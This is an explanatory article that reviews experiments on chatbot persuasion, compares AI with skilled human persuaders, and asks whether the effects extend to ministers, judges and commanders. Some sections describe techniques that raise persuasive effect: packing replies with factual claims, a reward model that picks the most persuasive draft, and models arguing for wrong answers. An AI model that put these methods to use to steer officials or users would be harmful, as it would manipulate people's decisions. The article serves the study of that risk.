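# AI persuasion in conversation and how far it reaches high-level decision-makers

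## What is measured, and who counts as a high-stakes target

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Today the AI is almost always a chatbot built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Campaigns, charities and advertisers have long hired people to persuade others. Since 2024, several large experiments have shown that a few minutes of typed conversation with a chatbot can also shift a person's opinion on a political issue.

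Nearly all the participants in these experiments came from online panels of people who take surveys for pay through companies such as Prolific. They had no power over the issue they discussed and lost nothing by changing their minds. It is much less clear whether the same chatbot would persuade a minister about to cancel a weapons programme, a judge passing sentence, or a general deciding whether to attack.

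### A short history

In 2021, a team at IBM led by Noam Slonim described in *Nature* an autonomous system that argued set motions against human debaters. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the system could not match the rhetorical performance of professionals.

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, researchers could ask a general-purpose model for a persuasive paragraph instead of building their own system. The typical study of 2023 and 2024 did this and tested a static message, a single text that the reader cannot reply to. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024; since extended to work from 2025) surveys this research and lists examples such as short arguments for a carbon tax and a ban on assault weapons, appeals for COVID-19 vaccination, and propaganda articles from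 GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

From 2024, participants could reply to the AI. That year, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a trial in which people argued with a chatbot about conspiracy theories they believed. Other teams ran live debates and conversations with voters. The largest project of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. In 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared chatbots with tournament winners, professional canvassers and champion debaters, and the chatbots outperformed them. In five years, the systems tested went from a purpose-built debating machine to products anyone can open in a browser. The participants have hardly changed since at least 2023 and are still usually people who signed up online.

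### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion here means changing a belief or a choice by communication. Noels and colleagues define it in a way that an experiment can test, as an intentional attempt to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction, which researchers judge by what the person then reports or does. If a conversation makes people think harder, and half end up more in favour and half more against, it has not persuaded in this sense, and its measured effect in the standard experiment would be about zero.

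Bribes and threats differ from persuasion because they change the consequences of each option rather than a person's view of the facts. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents affect one another's decisions, defines coercion as changing incentives through threats and imposed penalties, and persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its own reasoning. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, also separate the two and count "irresistible incentives" as coercion. A chatbot therefore persuades a judge if it changes her ruling by explaining a precedent, but coerces her if it does so by threatening to publish her medical records, even if the message is polite. A warning counts as persuasion if the speaker does not control the bad outcome, as when a pollster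 tells a politician, "This policy will lose you the election."

Deception about identity also falls outside the scope. A caller who poses as the minister's chief of staff relies on the chief of staff's authority, and experiments in which strangers argue a case don't measure how much that authority adds. Withholding an identity is milder than faking one. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues withheld it by not telling participants whether they were typing to a person or a machine.

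False claims about the topic itself are harder to separate out. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as the part of persuasion that works by bypassing a person's capacity to reason, and deception as a special case of manipulation. Some philosophers reserve the word "persuasion" for honest argument. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes this usage but does not follow it, because a person or system instructed to change someone's opinion is likely to mix rational and manipulative means. The experiments measure the combined effect of that mixture, including any effect of a chatbot's inaccurate claims, so only the broad sense of the word fits the data.

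### The standard experiment

Most of the dialogue trials share one design, as in the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues. Adults on Prolific pass a short writing test, read a consent form that mentions a possible conversation with an AI model, and receive one political issue at random. They rate their agreement with each of three statements about that issue from 0 to 100 and explain their views in their own words. The three ratings together give each participant's starting opinion.

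A computer then assigns the participant to a group at random. This gives the design most of its strength, because among thousands of participants, chance spreads stubborn, well-read and bored people about evenly across the groups. A clear gap between the groups at the end must therefore come from what happened to them after assignment.

A participant in the treatment group chats by text with a model that has been given instructions she cannot see. These set the position it argues for and usually the strategy it uses. One turn is a message from her and a reply from the model. She has to complete two turns before she may leave, and the chat closes after ten. The average conversation in the 2025 experiments lasted seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could have stopped after two turns and still been paid. In the 2026 contests, the median was six turns and 14 minutes.

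Participants in the control group of those contests also talk to ChatGPT-4o, but about a neutral, non-political topic. With this active control, any effect of chatting to a machine, or of answering the same questions twice in a quarter of an hour, appears in both groups, and the researchers remove it by subtracting one group's result from the other's. The subtraction does not remove every bias, because people whom a chatbot has just spent ten minutes urging towards a view may guess what the researchers hope to see and answer to please them, while the control group has no such clue. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness is a poor explanation for an effect that they could still detect months later.

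Participants then answer the same three questions again. People who quit before this point can distort the comparison, especially if one group loses more of them than another. In the 2026 contests, between 3.5% and 5.0% dropped out at this stage, and in two of the four studies the rate differed between groups. The researchers therefore recalculated AI's lead over the human persuaders under unfavourable assumptions about the people who dropped out, and the lead stayed above zero.

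Some teams use a different control condition, which changes what the result means. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used a video unrelated to politics as its control. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that leaned towards one side, and had the treatment group talk for at least five turns. Comparing with slanted cards measures only what conversation adds to slanted reading, while comparing with small talk measures the full effect of the persuasive conversation. The same figure from these two designs would therefore not mean that the chatbots were equally persuasive.

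### What a percentage-point effect means

The persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion between the people who had the persuasive conversation and the control group. Researchers usually give it in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they ask about a rise in fuel duty and get these four averages:

| Group | Before the chat | After the chat |
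|---|---|---|
| Persuasive chat | 46 | 58 |
| Unrelated chat (active control) | 48 | 50 |

The persuasive group rose by 12 points. The control group rose by 2 with no persuasion, perhaps because the proposal had become more familiar. The persuasive effect is 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points.

A cruder calculation compares only the final averages, 58 − 50, and gets 8 pp. It comes out too low because the persuasive group happened to start two points behind. Published estimates generally come from a regression, which corrects for the starting gap by the amount that the data justify:

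effect = (58 − 50) − b × (46 − 48) = 8 + 2b

Here b is the share of a one-point difference in opinion before the chat that remains in the ratings afterwards, among people in the same group. If all of it remains, b is 1 and the effect is 10 pp. If nine tenths remains, b is 0.9 and the effect is 9.8 pp. In real trials with thousands of people, the groups start with nearly the same average rating, so the choice of method hardly changes the result. Researchers adjust for the first rating anyway, because it predicts much of the second and adjusting for it narrows the margin of error. The 2026 contests also adjusted for the issue, for how many conversations the participant had already had, and for differences between individual persuaders and participants.

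A 10-point shift on this scale does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. If everyone moves from 10 to 20, they all remain firmly opposed, but if everyone moves from 46 to 56, they all cross the midpoint. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues also count how many initial opponents end up in support. In their charity experiment, a percentage point is instead a share of a £1 bonus, so 1 pp is one more penny for the charity per participant. A shift on one kind of outcome also doesn't convert into a shift on another, since Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour.

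An average effect does not show how much any one person moved. An effect of 10 pp could come from a hundred people who each moved by 10 points, from twenty who moved by 50 while eighty did not move, or from sixty who rose by 20, twenty who fell by 10 and twenty who stayed where they were. Researchers cannot confidently tell these cases apart with the standard experiment, because each participant has only one of the two conversations on a given issue, and nobody can observe how the same person would have answered in the other group. They can compare averages between kinds of people. A characteristic that makes the effect larger or smaller, such as knowledge of the issue, is called a moderator.

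The scale also ends at 100, so a participant who starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points. For this reason, the 2025 team chose the issues for its first set of conversations partly for their middling public support. This helps measure persuasion but excludes issues on which people have already made up their minds. An average of 10 pp is therefore a fair forecast for the mean of another large group from the same panel on similar issues. For a particular person, it is a starting guess, and whether a 10-point shift would change a yes to a no depends on how close they already were to the point where their answer would change.

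### The high-stakes target

A high-stakes target is an informed person whose own decision has large consequences, such as a minister, legislator, judge, senior civil servant or military commander. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories have to assess, in a definition that covers both "large populations" and "high-stakes decision-makers". Earlier, Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab (2023) gathered experts for the US Secret Service and the Army Cyber Institute to explore how an attacker might use microtargeting (tailoring messages to narrow groups or individuals) against high-value individuals in the armed forces and government, or people close to them.

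A person of this kind differs from a panel member in six ways that bear on persuasion:

- She usually knows the issue well, so fewer of a chatbot's facts are news to her.
- Her prior, meaning what she believed and how firmly before the conversation, often rests on years of work and a public record.
- Her staff and rival advisers can pick the argument apart, or put the opposite one, before she acts.
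- She is accountable, and will have to defend the decision to a parliament, a higher court or a superior.
- A bad decision can cost her the job or her reputation, whereas moving a slider on a survey costs nothing.
- Private secretaries, secure networks and a full diary guard access to her, and few strangers get 14 minutes of her attention.

Most of these differences should shrink the effect, but this is an assumption. Accountability could increase it, since someone who must give reasons in public may welcome a supply of good ones. Limiting who can reach an official protects her from strangers, but does little when she or the aide who drafts her briefing opens the chatbot.

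The panel trials barely test the presumption. In the 2026 contests, AI's lead over the human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, but this doesn't show how far AI moved them. A well-informed panel member is also very different from a finance minister with a department to advise her. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would never opt into such conversations may respond differently, and that a £1 donation is a low-stakes act. The term "high-stakes" can also mislead, because Akbulut and colleagues apply it to the subjects discussed (public policy, finance and health), while their 10,101 participants came from crowd-working platforms.

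The gap is in external validity, which is how far a result from one group and setting holds in another. Signatories to the European code commit to ensuring it in their model tests, and one way to do this under the code is to document where a test departs from the real situation. For a panel trial meant to predict the effect on a minister, that documentation would include all six differences. Akbulut and colleagues hold that inducing real harm in human subjects is indefensible, and that principle rules out the most direct test, which would be trying to talk a serving official into a bad decision.

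## How AI compares with skilled human persuaders

Ministers, judges and generals already hear from people whose job is to persuade them, including lobbyists, barristers, advisers and foreign diplomats. How much a chatbot adds to that pressure depends partly on whether it persuades better than they do. The main contests between AI and skilled humans measure only how much each changes ordinary panel members' opinions in typed conversations. In the largest and most recent of them, AI changed opinions more than the skilled humans did.

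### The 2026 contests

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues matched listeners from Prolific in real time with either an AI model or a human persuader. In the three contests that measured opinions, the persuader argued for one of ten positions on British policy. The team used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All the models had instructions to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in the team's 2025 experiments.

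The human persuaders ranged from ordinary panel members to people who persuade for a living. Both the random and the selected laypeople came from Prolific, but the selected laypeople had first come through a four-round online persuasion tournament, where the only feedback was whether they had advanced. The elite debaters had competed at world championship level. Each of them held about five practice conversations with real panel members, about 90 minutes in total, to get used to the chat interface. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and received the issues seven days in advance. Expert persuaders could choose their issues, do research beforehand and win cash bonuses of £1,000.

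| Persuader | People | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp |
| AI models | | about 13 to 14 pp |

Skill clearly mattered among the humans. Tournament winners were about 50% more persuasive than random laypeople, and debaters were more persuasive still. But AI's effect was nearly twice that of the tournament winners. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because most of their experience was in speaking to people rather than typing to them. AI outperformed the canvassers by 5.9 percentage points (95% CI 4.3 to 7.5).

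Relying too heavily on facts doesn't explain why the human persuaders did worse than AI. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, and AI outperformed them by 6.0 percentage points. Tiredness doesn't explain the result either, since human persuaders did not get worse over many conversations in a row.

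AI's lead appeared in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners. It also held among people taking part for the first time. In a separate contest, AI raised more money for charity than canvassers did. When the researchers asked listeners about their opinions again five to ten months later, AI's lead over humans had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points.

### What coaching changed

The debaters had practised without feedback on how persuasive they were. For the second contest, the researchers built a coaching tool that provided this feedback. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance, and see what the AI would have written at key moments in a conversation.

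The debaters' average effect rose from 8.3 to 9.7 percentage points, and AI's lead over them fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points. Coaching may not explain all of the gain, because the two averages come from different contests, with 56 debaters in the first and 43 in the second. If the weaker or less committed debaters skipped the second contest, the average would have risen even if nobody had improved.

The length and speed of the debaters' messages hardly changed after coaching. Their messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive before coaching, compared with 59 words and 110 seconds afterwards. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

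### Why no individual beat the AI

Because a group's average can hide a few highly persuasive individuals, the researchers calculated 318 individual estimates for the human persuaders in the first two contests. Some people have more than one estimate because the researchers counted coached debaters as a separate group. No estimate exceeded the AI's effect of 13.9 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that the human averages were so far below the AI's. The other part is that persuaders within a group differed little from one another. Among the elite debaters, the statistical model found no variation between individuals beyond what chance would produce. The researchers did not want to assume that all 56 were equally good, so they substituted the typical variation within the other groups, a standard deviation of 0.7 pp. If the debaters' true effects follow a bell curve around 8.3 pp with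 that spread, about two thirds of them lie between 7.6 and 9.0 pp. A debater who equalled the AI would be

(13.9 − 8.3) / 0.7 = 8

standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible.

The figure of 0.7 is less certain than this arithmetic makes it look. The 56 debaters held 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. Suppose that results vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 15 points, for reasons unrelated to the persuader. A debater's average over 18 conversations would then have a random error of about 15/√18, or 3.5 points, so some debaters would look better than the AI by luck. A model of this kind treats most of that scatter as chance and places each person's estimate close to the group's average. It would easily miss a debater whose true effect was 10 or 11 pp. A debater at 14 pp is much less likely to have been in the group, but the result doesn't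 rule out that such a person exists.

### Studies that found a smaller lead, or none

In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Prolific members took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, and the others chatted with a persuader during each question. The persuader was either another participant, who earned money for succeeding, or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On about half of the questions, chosen at random, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

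They chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for the human persuaders. Some of them would have chosen that answer anyway, so the people who took the quiz alone give a better baseline. This table shows the share of correct answers:

| Quiz taken | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
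| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. The quiz measured people's choices rather than their opinions, and some people followed bad advice even though it cost them money. The sums were small, and most quiz takers still rejected the wrong answers.

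Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank by roughly a point per question, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. The human persuaders stayed level. Claude lost ground mainly when it argued for wrong answers, and an exploratory analysis suggests that quiz takers who caught it doing so became less willing to follow its advice. After a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, she followed its advice on 60.5% of later questions, down from 72.6%. Catching a human persuader in the same way made no significant difference. An official who uses the same assistant every week would have many more chances than a quiz taker to notice that it was misleading her, if she could find out the right answer.

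The second experiment replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3, and AI's lead mostly disappeared. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek 62.6% of the time and human persuaders 59.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek still did better at steering people to wrong answers, by 34.7% to 28.2%. The researchers reused the human persuaders' results from the first experiment, which weakens the comparison.

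Liu and colleagues linked Claude's advantage partly to its use of words that express total certainty, such as "completely". But AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders in the 2026 contests and still won, so such words can't explain in general why AI persuades well.

Other work from 2025 suggests that AI and humans are about equally persuasive. Liu and colleagues cite *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), in which models were as persuasive as human partners in Hebrew discussions of controversial topics, even though participants knew when they were talking to an AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and humans.

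The difference was a Hedges' g of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the gap between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. If opinions on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 is half a point, and the top of the interval is a little over 2 points. On the same assumption, AI's 6-point lead over the elite debaters would be a g of 0.24.

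The meta-analysis and the 2026 contests cover different things, so their results don't conflict. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025. Seven of their 12 comparisons tested a single static message, five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Two comparisons measured how effective people thought a message was, not whether it changed their views. Results also varied widely between studies, and the researchers estimate that about three quarters of that variation came from something other than sampling error. When they analyzed model, format and topic together, AI did better against humans in dialogue than with single messages. They warn that, with so many factors and only 12 results, this analysis could be fitting noise. Even so, a near-zero average across mostly older models and mostly static messages is weak evidence of how persuasive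 a 2026 model would be in conversation.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

Much human persuasion in politics comes from advertisements, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compares these with chatbots. Researchers recruited 12,988 people on Prolific in August 2025. Some watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others discussed the issue with one of four chatbots that argued the same side, and a control group watched a nonpolitical video.

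The advocate's video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points over the control group. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and even the weakest, Grok 4, by 18.8. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with the 13.9 percentage points in the 2026 contests.

The researchers planned a similar comparison on the minimum wage, but the human video showed up as a blank page. They instead used the 9.7-point effect of a human advertisement from an earlier study, which they reduced to 5.9 points to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points. This is weaker evidence than the immigration result because the comparison between the chatbots and that advertisement was not randomized.

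The treatments also differed in length. The median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted a minute at most. The conversation persuaded more people than the video did, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's skill from that of the extra time and the chance to reply. A human who chatted with each participant for the same length of time might also have beaten the video. The earlier study, which used a similar setting and older models, had found no significant difference between chatbots and human advertisements. This change is consistent with newer models being more persuasive, and it helps explain why the meta-analysis, which includes the earlier study, differs from the 2026 results.

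### Winning a debate and changing a mind

In formal debates, AI's results look closer to human level. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion in front of an audience. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, faced 20 experienced human debaters over six turns. Five raters read each debate without knowing who had written which side, named a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities.

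Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. With 500 verdicts, five for each of 100 debates, the margin of error is at least 4 points either way, so the result is indistinguishable from an even contest. Raters generally scored the model higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and equal to them on most matters of substance, such as convincingness, evidence and originality.

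A verdict on who won a debate doesn't measure whether the rater was persuaded. A rater who opposes a wealth tax can decide that the side proposing it won because it answered every objection, and still oppose the tax. The win rate also compares the debaters only with each other, without a control group, so it would be about 50% whether both could move a listener by one point or by 15. And because raters hear both sides, strong cases for and against the motion can cancel out and leave their opinions unchanged.

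The debaters also answer each other, whereas in the 2026 contests the AI answered the listener. If the listener objected that a policy would cost too much, the AI could respond, and nobody was there to point out what it left out. A judge who hears counsel for both sides is in roughly the position of the debate raters. A minister who asks a chatbot about a policy is closer to the listeners in the contests, unless she also asks it for the opposing case.

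Belluzzo and colleagues found that raters' own opinions tended to shift towards the side they had named as the winner, whether that side was the AI or a human. Good debating might have persuaded the raters, or they might have adjusted their stated opinions to match their verdicts, and the shift alone isn't enough to tell which. Roush (2025), in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, reports that debate coaches preferred the cases and evidence of DeepDebater, an automated system for policy debate. Such expert judgements of quality don't establish persuasion either, because a coach can admire how a case is constructed without coming to believe it.

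### Who was missing from the contests

Hackenburg and colleagues note that they tested only text conversations. Humans might do better or worse by voice, on video or face to face, and the researchers mention courtrooms and negotiations as places where rapport and the persuader's standing may matter more. They also cite two studies that suggest the difference may not be large. One found that political messages on video persuaded only slightly better than the same kind of message in text, and the other found that skilled, non-judgemental listening added nothing to the effect of video conversations. The conversations they tested are closer to an official's typed exchange with an AI assistant than to a lobbyist making a case over lunch.

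The chat interface may also have slowed the humans down. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Professionals who persuade by text would normally have prepared answers ready to paste. Since the speed and length of the AI's replies seem to account for much of its lead, a human team with many prepared answers might have narrowed the gap.

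The researchers also concede that other persuaders, such as experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, might do better than the groups they tested. These persuaders more closely resemble the people who try to influence governments. A trade negotiator has spent years learning what the other side can accept, while none of the debaters or canvassers had comparable knowledge of the panel member they met.

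All the persuaders and listeners in the contests were strangers. The researchers note that messages between friends, or from doctors to their patients, can be unusually effective because of the relationship, so AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows and trusts. For a minister, the alternative to AI is often a civil servant or political adviser who has worked with her for years, and the contests included nobody in that position.

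## Evidence or psychological tactics: what makes AI conversations persuasive

The AI models that outperformed debaters and canvassers in 2026 had instructions to persuade by giving information. Many theories of political persuasion would have recommended a different approach. According to theories of politically motivated reasoning, people accept or reject facts to suit the groups they belong to, so a persuader does better to tell a story or appeal to the listener's values. Other researchers hold that new facts shift most people's views in the direction the facts support, whatever their politics.

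Hackenburg and colleagues tested both views in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

### Eight sets of instructions

For each persuasive conversation, a computer picked one of eight prompts, the written instructions a model receives before it starts talking. The basic prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, while the other seven each described a strategy. The table shows how much each prompt added to the basic prompt's persuasive effect across all the experiments, and how many factual claims the models made per conversation in the last experiment.

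| Prompt | What the model had to do | Gain over basic prompt | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 pp | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Read descriptions of all the strategies and use any or none | +1.37 pp | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine techniques found in transcripts of UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 pp | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar or important ones, agree | +0.04 pp | 12.0 |
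| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | −0.02 pp | 6.9 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | | 4.3 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's core moral values | −0.78 pp | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's views first, then argue | −1.53 pp | 2.4 |

The information prompt had an average persuasive effect of 10.60 percentage points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The debate prompt was slightly more persuasive in the first round of conversations, but the information prompt was the most persuasive in the other three. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, which specified no strategy.

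These two strategies may work better for people than for chatbots. Human canvassers have changed attitudes through deep canvassing on doorsteps, but a listener may not believe that a machine cares about her views, and a chatbot has no personal experiences to share. The researchers make a similar point and caution that they tested only how well AI carries out these strategies. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded 1,000 of the conversations, and its grades indicated that the models had mostly followed the strategy in their prompt, but no human checked them. The ranking applies only to opinions, because information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to take political action.

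### Counting claims

The researchers suspected that the information prompt worked because it put more facts into the conversation. To test this, they measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. For example, "Waiting lists fell by a fifth after the reform" would count, but "everyone deserves decent care" would not.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages written by the AI persuaders. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

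The researchers then averaged the number of claims and the final opinions for each of the eight prompts in each of the four rounds of conversations. Because the prompts were assigned at random, the groups of participants were alike apart from the prompt. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 percentage points in average final opinion (95% CI 0.23 to 0.38).

The figure of 0.30 points per claim is an average, and some prompts fit it badly. In the last experiment, the basic prompt produced 17.5 fewer claims than the information prompt, so it should have been 5.2 points less persuasive, but the gap was only 2.8. The norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Facts about what other people think may be less persuasive than facts about the policy.

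Claim density also explained much of the difference in persuasiveness between the experiments' other conditions, such as the choice of model or training method. The predicted number of claims in each condition accounted for 44% of the variation across all conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5. Both percentages describe differences between conditions, so they don't show how much claim density explains why one listener changes her mind and another doesn't.

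After the conversation, participants also rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot". Prompts that scored higher on this were more persuasive, so the pattern is unlikely to come from how GPT-4o counted claims.

### Slowing the AI down

A prompt that asks for facts may also change a model's tone and message length, so comparing prompts can't isolate the effect of the claims. In the 2026 contests, Hackenburg and colleagues intervened more directly by holding one version of the AI to the pace of an elite debater.

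They delayed each of its replies by about 92 seconds. Controlling the length was harder, because models with instructions to write about 50 words often wrote more or fewer. The researchers therefore reset each model's word target every day:

today's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

The new target length is (E − pM) / (1 − p), where E is the intended average length, p is the share of planned conversations already finished, and M is the model's average length so far. For example, if the intended average is 51 words and the first quarter of the conversations averaged 63, the new target is (51 − 0.25 × 63) / 0.75 = 47 words. The final average will then be 51 if the remaining conversations average 47 words. In the experiment, the actual average was 55 words.

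The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed, and was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive (95% CI 2.8 to 5.5). Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations lasted almost as many turns as at full speed (6.4 against 6.5), so the drop in persuasion didn't come from shorter conversations.

Listeners' ratings of the constrained AI dropped most on information. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only 6 or 7. But they found the constrained AI more human.

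This is the best causal evidence that volume matters, but the constraint changed message length, reply speed and the number of claims together. Length alone probably doesn't explain the effect, because the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were included in one statistical model. Speed is harder to rule out. Over 6.4 turns, a listener spent about ten minutes waiting for replies, which gave her time to think of objections or lose interest. The researchers acknowledge that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to evaluate and counter what they read.

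Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The researchers fitted a line on which each doubling of the number of claims goes with the same gain in persuasion, so the thirtieth claim would add much less than the third. Once they adjusted for claim density, AI at full speed had no clear advantage over humans.

The debaters were more persuasive than their claim counts would suggest, however. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies roughly 3 claims before coaching and 4 to 5 afterwards. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but only matched their persuasiveness. The debaters may have chosen better claims or tailored them better to what the listener had just written. Either would mean that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims.

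The result also implies that AI's lead should carry over only partly to speech. The full-speed AI's average reply would take about two minutes to say aloud. An official can take in far more claims in ten minutes by reading a chatbot's answers than by hearing them in a briefing.

### Training a model to persuade

Post-training is the further training developers give a language model after its initial training on text, for example to teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether post-training aimed at persuasion would make models more persuasive.

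The method that worked used a reward model, a second AI model that scores possible replies:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o, in which participants had rated their opinions before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the participant's opinion would change.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and 20 in the last experiment.
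4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The method doesn't change the persuading model. The model drafts several answers, and a separate selector picks the one it rates most persuasive.

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of open models, which anyone can download and retrain, by 2.32 percentage points from a base of 7.3. The smallest one tested, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.63 points for models that their developers had already trained extensively, possibly because these models give more uniform replies, which would leave the reward model less to choose from.

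Training the open models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. The table compares these gains with those from other changes.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | +3.6 pp |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 pp |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | +2.9 pp |
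| Reward model, open models | +2.3 pp |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | +2.3 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | +1.6 pp |
| Reward model, developer-trained models | +0.6 pp |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 pp (not significant) |

The gain from conversation is relative to a static 200-word message, which itself had an effect of 6.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for GPT-4.5. The conversations took far longer than reading the message, so the gain reflects more time and material as well as the chance to reply.

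The gain from computing power comes from a line fitted through 17 models whose training computing power varied more than ten-thousandfold. The line was slightly steeper among the open models, which the researchers had post-trained identically, at 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among the developer-trained models, the gain was 0.32 points and could be zero. OpenAI has not published the size of its GPT-4o versions, but the researchers assume that they are equally large and attribute the 3.5-point difference between them to post-training. If they are right, a routine update by a developer can add more persuasiveness than a hundredfold increase in computing power, which adds 3.2 points according to the fitted line.

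Models have not clearly become more persuasive since spring 2025. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o each had an effect of about 15 points that spring, while the models in the 2026 contests had an effect of about 14. The comparison is loose because the 2025 experiment covered hundreds of issues and the 2026 contests covered only ten, which the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue.

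Combining the best model, prompt, training and tailoring had a larger effect. In 500 conversations that used the combinations researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. Tailoring contributed little, adding less than half a point on average.

The researchers conclude that even people with little computing power could build a highly persuasive AI and bypass the safeguards on the big commercial models. Their method doesn't fully show this, because the reward model that improved the small Llama was a version of GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's paid service. Anyone copying the method without OpenAI would need another capable model to do the scoring, as well as tens of thousands of conversations with people's opinions recorded before and after.

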